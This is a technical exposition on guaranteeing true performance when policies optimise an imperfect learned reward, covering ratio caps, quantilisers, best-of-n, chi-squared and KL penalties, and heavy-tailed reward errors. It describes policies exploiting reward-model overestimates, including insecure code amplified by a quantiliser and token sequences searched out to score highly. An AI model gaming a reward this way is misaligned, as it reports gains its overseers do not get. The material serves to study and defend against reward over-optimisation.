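For reward error, the choice of norm can hide assumptions. Under the l1 norm, an error of 0.4 in one score is the same size as errors of 0.2 in each of two scores, and the range from 0.2 to 1.4 depends on using this norm. With the l∞ norm, the greedy policy has the best guarantee for every size of error.

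## Guarantees from limiting how far the policy moves

The l1 error counts every possible response equally, including the many that no model is likely to write. If we instead weight each error by how often π0 gives the response, a developer can estimate the average error by sampling responses from π0 and asking people to rate them. This average can be small even if the error on one response is very large, as long as π0 rarely gives that response. But the guarantee then covers only policies that stay close to π0.

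### A cap on the probability ratio

Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the cost of response y, for instance the amount by which r̂ overestimates it, or zero if r̂ does not. Suppose the policy makes no response more than M times as likely as π0 does, so that π(y) ≤ M·π0(y) for every y. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all responses gives

Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ M · Σ π0(y)·c(y).

The policy's expected cost is therefore at most M times that of the reference policy π0. If the learned reward's average overestimate under π0 is ε, the policy's true value is at least its learned value minus Mε.

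This is the coverage bound from the three-response example, with π0 as the data distribution, except that the developer fixes M before training. The inequality then holds for any ε, as in robust satisficing, with M as the rate.

In the earlier case, one response in a million from π0 has an error of 10. The average overestimate under π0 is 0.00001, so a policy with M = 1,000 has an average overestimate of at most 0.01. A pilot sample of 1,000 responses would almost certainly miss the bad response, but this hardly matters when the error is so small on average. If the error were a million instead of 10, the true average under π0 would be 1, the pilot estimate would still almost certainly be zero, and the policy's average overestimate could reach 1,000.

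Noise in the ratings is less of a problem. If the ratings are right on average, noise makes the overestimates look larger on average, which is the safe direction for an error. But the cap M also multiplies any sampling uncertainty, so an estimate of ε that is accurate to 0.03 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.5 when M = 16.

The bound Mε can be very loose. A capped policy does worst when it concentrates on the 1/M of π0's responses with the largest overestimates, so the average error over that share is also a valid bound. For normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, ε is 0.04. At M = 100, Mε is 4.0, while the average error among the worst 1% of responses is only 0.27. Calculating the tighter bound requires knowing the shape of the upper tail, which is much harder to estimate than an average.

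### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor designed an agent around this cap, called a quantiliser, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes it as an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. A quantiliser ranks responses by r̂ and samples from π0 restricted to the top fraction q. At q = 1 it is π0, and as q goes to zero it approaches the greedy policy. The restriction multiplies the remaining probabilities by at most 1/q, so M = 1/q. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantiliser is therefore at most 10 times that of π0, for every cost function.

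No other policy with this guarantee has a higher learned value. The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose a policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times π0's for every cost function. Choose a cost of 1 for one response y and 0 for all the others. The two expected costs are then π(y) and π0(y), so π(y) ≤ π0(y)/q. Since y could be any response, the policy must obey the cap everywhere.

2. Under the cap, the way to get the highest learned value is to give the top-scoring response as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The result is the quantiliser.

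In the three-response example with a uniform π0, the quantiliser with q = 2/3 is the even split between A and B. With M = 1.5 and ε = 0.4/3, it can lose at most 0.2, which again gives a guarantee of 0.7.

A developer who knows ε can also work out the best q. Including another response raises the guarantee as long as its score exceeds the current guarantee. The greedy policy has a guarantee of 0.6 and B scores 0.8, so including B raises the guarantee to 0.7. C's score of 0.2 is then too low to help.

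For a language model, a developer can sample n responses from π0 and return one of the top k at random. The sample contains n·π0(y) copies of response y on average, and each copy has at most a 1/k chance of being returned. Therefore, the cap M = n/k holds exactly, even for small samples.

### Best-of-n sampling

Setting k = 1 gives best-of-n sampling, so its M is at most n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities when no two responses have the same score:

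π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Here F(y) is the probability that a draw from π0 scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Since the two differ by π0(y), and a^n − b^n ≤ n(a − b) when 0 ≤ b ≤ a ≤ 1, the same cap holds. The actual ratio can be much smaller. In the three-response example, π0 returns A a third of the time and best-of-10 returns it 98% of the time, so the ratio is only 2.9.

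Beirami and colleagues also prove that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers use as the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

Best-of-n looks close to π0 even when judged by the upper bound on its KL divergence. For n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tested, the KL divergence is at most 10, but the probability of the top response can rise by a factor of nearly 60,000. With an average overestimate of 0.001, the ratio bound on the loss would be 60.

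A quantiliser with q = 1/n has the same cap as best-of-n and, by the optimality result, at least as high a learned value. Best-of-n reaches the cap only at the very top of the ranking. For n = 10, when π0 has many possible responses, each of them rare, the quantiliser's responses average the 95th percentile of π0's responses by learned reward, and best-of-10's average about the 91st.

### The chi-squared bound

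If the error has a finite variance under π0, the limit on the loss can grow much more slowly than M. Let g = r̂ − r* be the error, with average ḡ and standard deviation σ under π0. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared change in relative probability:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = Σ π0(y) · (π(y)/π0(y) − 1)².

The amount by which r̂ overstates the policy's gain over π0 is

⟨π − π0, g⟩ = Σ π0(y) · (π(y)/π0(y) − 1) · (g(y) − ḡ).

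Subtracting ḡ makes no difference because π and π0 both add up to one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the product of the root-mean-square sizes of the two factors. Hence

true gain ≥ learned gain − σ · √χ²(π ‖ π0).

Adding a constant to either reward does not change this bound, unlike the bound of Tang and colleagues, which uses the uncentred error. When A's score is 0.4 too high, σ is 0.189 and the greedy policy has χ² = 2, so the deduction is 0.267. Subtracting this from the learned gain of 0.333 gives a guarantee of 0.067, which is exactly the true gain.

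A policy with cap M has a chi-squared divergence (χ²) of at most M − 1. At M = 100 and σ = 0.1, the loss is therefore at most 1.0. The simple ratio bound gives 4.0 for normally distributed errors. For best-of-16, χ² is at most 7.3, and the loss is at most 2.7σ.

### Chi-squared penalties in training

A developer can build this bound into training by replacing the KL penalty with (β/2)·χ². The optimal policy then multiplies each response's original probability π0(y) by (r̂(y) − t)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where the threshold t makes the new probabilities add up to one. This multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty makes no response more than 11 times as likely, while the KL penalty can make one about 22,000 times as likely.

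Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this idea into a small change to DPO. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces log(π/π0) in the DPO loss with

π/π0 + log(π/π0)

and clips large differences between the two responses. The first term comes from a chi-squared penalty and the second from a KL penalty. They keep the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the policy would then no longer determine the rewards of those responses.

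One of their examples shows why the linear growth matters. A safe response worth 0.5 has probability 1/2 under π0. Two rare responses, worth 1 and 0, have probability 1/(2n) each, and all other responses are worth 0. With n comparisons, the data have a fair chance of containing neither rare response, and the reward model may then score the one worth 0 above the one worth 1.

For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and earns 0.02, compared with π0's 0.25. The χPO policy gives that response about 0.5% of the time and earns 0.50. A KL penalty of 0.2 would also have worked here, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no KL penalty works well.

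With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall relative to a comparison policy π\* is provably at most of order √(C/n), where C is the average of π\*/π0 over the responses of π\*. DPO's guarantee depends on the coverage of every candidate policy, not just π\*. The χPO bound assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the model can represent the optimal regularised policy. The bound's constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on C, which the developer does not know.

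Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. In the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the win rates were almost the same, at 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, they fell to 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO's win rate was 51.6% and DPO's was 0.5%. χPO was therefore much less sensitive to poor settings, but its best result was not noticeably better than DPO's. Part of this robustness comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a chi-squared term to DPO's KL term at the same β.

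The same penalty works without training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) sample responses from π0 and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. On GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their method's accuracy did not decline. They also prove that for any selection method, there are cases in which the shortfall is at least a quarter of √C times the root-mean-square reward error, which comes to 0.1 when C = 16 and the error is 0.1. No method can therefore improve on the chi-squared approach by more than a constant factor in every case.

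### Rewards that correlate under the reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe the reward error by a correlation instead of a standard deviation. They call r̂ a correlated proxy if its correlation ω with r* is positive over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Liu and colleagues built their adversary's set of rewards from this condition.

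To get a guarantee, we rescale both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy. The learned reward is then ω times the true reward plus √(1 − ω²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the chi-squared bound, the remainder can add at most √χ² to the policy's learned gain. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of its own reward, we get

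true gain ≥ (1/ω) · [learned gain − √((1 − ω²) · χ²(η^π ‖ η^π0))].

The occupancy measures here are normalised to sum to one. With ω = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a learned gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.5. At χ² = 9, even a learned gain of 1.5 guarantees no true gain, because the deduction is larger, at 1.8.

For a single prompt, any positive correlation ω between the learned and true rewards allows some improvement. If z is the rescaled learned reward and the policy multiplies each π0(y) by 1 + s·z(y), with s small enough to keep every factor positive, the true reward rises by exactly s·ω standard deviations. Over many steps, a policy usually cannot adjust its visit frequencies this freely, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

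They also explain why the penalty should apply to occupancy measures rather than action probabilities. In their diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the reference policy, yet over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities cannot give a lower bound on the true gain. Since the occupancy measure is hard to compute, their algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimates the divergence from its output.

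The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. In the language model task, each response is a single action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
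| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −12.3 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – | – |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

Training without a penalty ended far below the reference policy in every task. Penalising changes in occupancy rather than action probabilities made a large difference for glucose control, where neither action penalty beat the reference policy. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In the language model task, the difference was 0.13, while the KL results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.27. The researchers also used the true reward to select each penalty's strength. Without access to r*, a developer would have to estimate ω from ratings.

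### Why a KL limit fails for heavy-tailed errors

The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy can make very rare responses vastly more likely while barely increasing the divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit therefore doesn't bound the average learned reward when that reward is heavy-tailed under π0, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. For any target average and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

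Suppose that π0's errors exceed t with probability t^(−3), for t of at least 1. The average error is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so nothing looks unusual in a typical sample. An error above 10^8 has probability 10^(−24). Now suppose the policy raises this probability to 0.0001 and scales down all other probabilities slightly.

- The KL divergence is about 0.0001 · log(0.0001/10^(−24)) = 0.0001 · 46, or roughly 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).
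- The expected error rises by at least 0.0001 · 10^8 = 10,000.

Moving further into the tail reduces the KL divergence and, if the probability is chosen suitably, increases the expected error. The exponential moment in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is infinite here, so that inequality does not limit the error either. The same policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 10^16 and a largest probability ratio of 10^20, so a modest limit on either would rule it out.

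A policy that stays close to π0 can have an enormous learned reward but achieve little or none of the gain in true value that this score predicts. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.005 can change the true value by at most about 0.05, by Pinsker's inequality. Kwa and colleagues similarly prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence close to zero has almost the same true value as π0.

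The theorem also does not imply that training would find such a policy. In the worked case, training would have to find responses that π0 gives once in 10^24 attempts. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing.

When the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. This result can fail without independence. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a bell curve and the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but only mediocre responses have any error. Selecting the highest scores then brings the average true reward back to zero, because the top scores all belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some form of dependence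 explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and with Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

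Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Such a small gain for so much divergence suggests a light tail. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the learned reward, not of its error. The error could be heavy-tailed even if the score is light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

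Later work places the three limits on one scale. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α,

log(Σ π0(y) · (π(y)/π0(y))^α) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. By Hölder's inequality, limiting this divergence bounds the average error whenever the error's moment of order α/(α − 1) is finite. If the error's tail probability falls as t^(−3), its moments below order 3 are finite, so any α above 1.5 is enough.

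Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for tails like e^(−t^θ), including θ below 1, where a KL limit fails. For best-of-n, they show that the reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ) under such tails. In their experiments, higher-order penalties kept learned and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. They made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially or attacked the reward model with chosen tokens, so the results do not show how often ordinary reward models have such tails.

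The following table compares the requirements. The last column applies each bound to errors with the tail t^(−3).

| Limit on the policy | Requirement on the error under π0 | Most that r̂ can overstate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio π/π0 at most M | Finite average overestimate ε | Mε, for the value | 15 at M = 10 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Finite standard deviation σ | σ√χ², for the gain over π0 | 2.6 at χ² = 9 |
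| KL divergence | Finite exponential moment | (KL + log moment)/λ, for the value | No limit |

### Harmful reference policies and very large ratios

All these bounds compare the policy with π0, so they are only as good as π0. If π0 gives insecure code in 1% of its answers and the reward model scores those answers highest, a 0.01-quantiliser gives insecure code every time. The bound still holds, because the rate of insecure code has risen by exactly the permitted factor of 100. A reference policy can also look safer than it is if the reward model's overestimates and underestimates of its responses cancel out, so ε counts only overestimates.

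Probability ratios also multiply across the tokens of a response. If training makes each token 10% more likely than before, a 500-token response becomes about 5 × 10^20 times as likely. To keep the ratio for the whole response below 10, the average increase per token would have to stay under 0.5%. Best-of-n and quantilisers cap the ratio for the whole response because they select complete responses, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no built-in cap.

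These bounds can certify best-of-16 with a reasonably accurate reward model, but they are useless when a policy moves much further, as ordinary policies can. The best training run of Wang and colleagues had a KL divergence of 32.5 at its peak. By Jensen's inequality, 1 + χ² is at least the exponential of the KL divergence, here about 10^14. The chi-squared bound would therefore allow a loss of more than ten million standard deviations of the reward error, even though the policy's gold reward had improved.

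The ratio also multiplies when an agent makes many decisions. Applying a quantiliser with q = 1/8 separately to two decisions allows a joint ratio of 64, while applying it once to the pair keeps the ratio at 8. With 20 separate decisions and q = 1/2, the joint ratio can reach about a million. If the decisions do not affect one another and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each, the expected total still rises by at most a factor of 1/q. This bound is not guaranteed when the harm comes from a combination of decisions, such as 20 unremarkable payments that together empty an account. Quantilising whole plans would restore the factor of 1/q, but the agent would have to sample and rank complete plans before acting.
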